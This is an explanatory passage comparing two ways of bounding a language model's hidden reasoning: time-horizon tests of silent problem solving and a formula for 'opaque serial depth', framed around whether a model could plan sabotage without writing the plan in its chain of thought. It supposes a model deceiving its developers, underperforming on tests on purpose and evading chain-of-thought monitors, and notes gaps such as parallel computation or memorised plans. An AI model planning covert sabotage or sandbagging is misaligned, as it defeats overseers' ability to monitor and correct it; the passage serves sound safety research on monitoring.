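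Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule to settle such cases. Text counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, if developers haven't added new symbols without human meanings, and if they haven't altered the model to use the words as a code for some other kind of data. For an ordinary language model with L layers, activations of width d and a text of S word pieces, the depth is then roughly

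L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. For 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 pieces, this gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the width adds only 240, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source model with a written chain of thought above 17,000, and depths have grown slowly in recent years.

### What each allows a developer to conclude

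Suppose a developer wants to claim that her model can't plan an act of sabotage without writing any of the plan down.

With Greenblatt's method, she would estimate that such a plan takes a person at least an hour, and show that the model rarely solves hour-long problems silently. This has all the weaknesses of other arguments from time horizons. Her tests can easily underestimate what the model could do, because it could be better at sabotage than at maths, it could do badly on purpose, or the developer could have missed a prompt that improves its performance.

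Opaque serial depth doesn't have these problems. It measures the network's own computation, and a proven bound on it holds for every input. If the bound is 5,160, the model cannot carry out a longer silent chain of computation, even if it is deceptive. A developer can also calculate the bound before training, when she can still choose a different design.

But nobody knows how many operations it takes to plan sabotage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result which implies, under widely believed conjectures, that circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with problem size can't solve every planning problem in a Markov decision process. This is a good reason to expect shallow networks to struggle with long plans, but it concerns what happens as problems grow, so we can't use it to determine whether 5,160 steps are enough for a particular plan. The bound also doesn't limit how much a network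 does in parallel, or rule out its using a plan memorised in training.

Connecting the two measurements would require a conversion rate between human minutes and operations, and there is probably no fixed rate. Writing a problem out five times adds only two or three steps per layer, or about 3% in the example above, yet it can noticeably improve a model's answers. Silent horizons have also been doubling every nine months while depth has hardly changed, at least in open-source models. Training seems to be increasing how much thinking models can do in the same number of steps, so a depth that is reassuring this year might not be next year.

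A low depth doesn't guarantee an informative chain of thought either. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately ignore ordinary training that makes the text hard to follow, because they want a number that people can agree on in advance. They note that the chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that its current models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Greater depth may have contributed, but the cause is unclear.

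Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies report depth alongside direct tests of silent reasoning and of how well people can monitor the chain of thought. A large jump in depth would be a reason to distrust silent horizons measured on earlier models and to test the new one from scratch. Even if depth stays the same, companies have to repeat the tests after each round of training.
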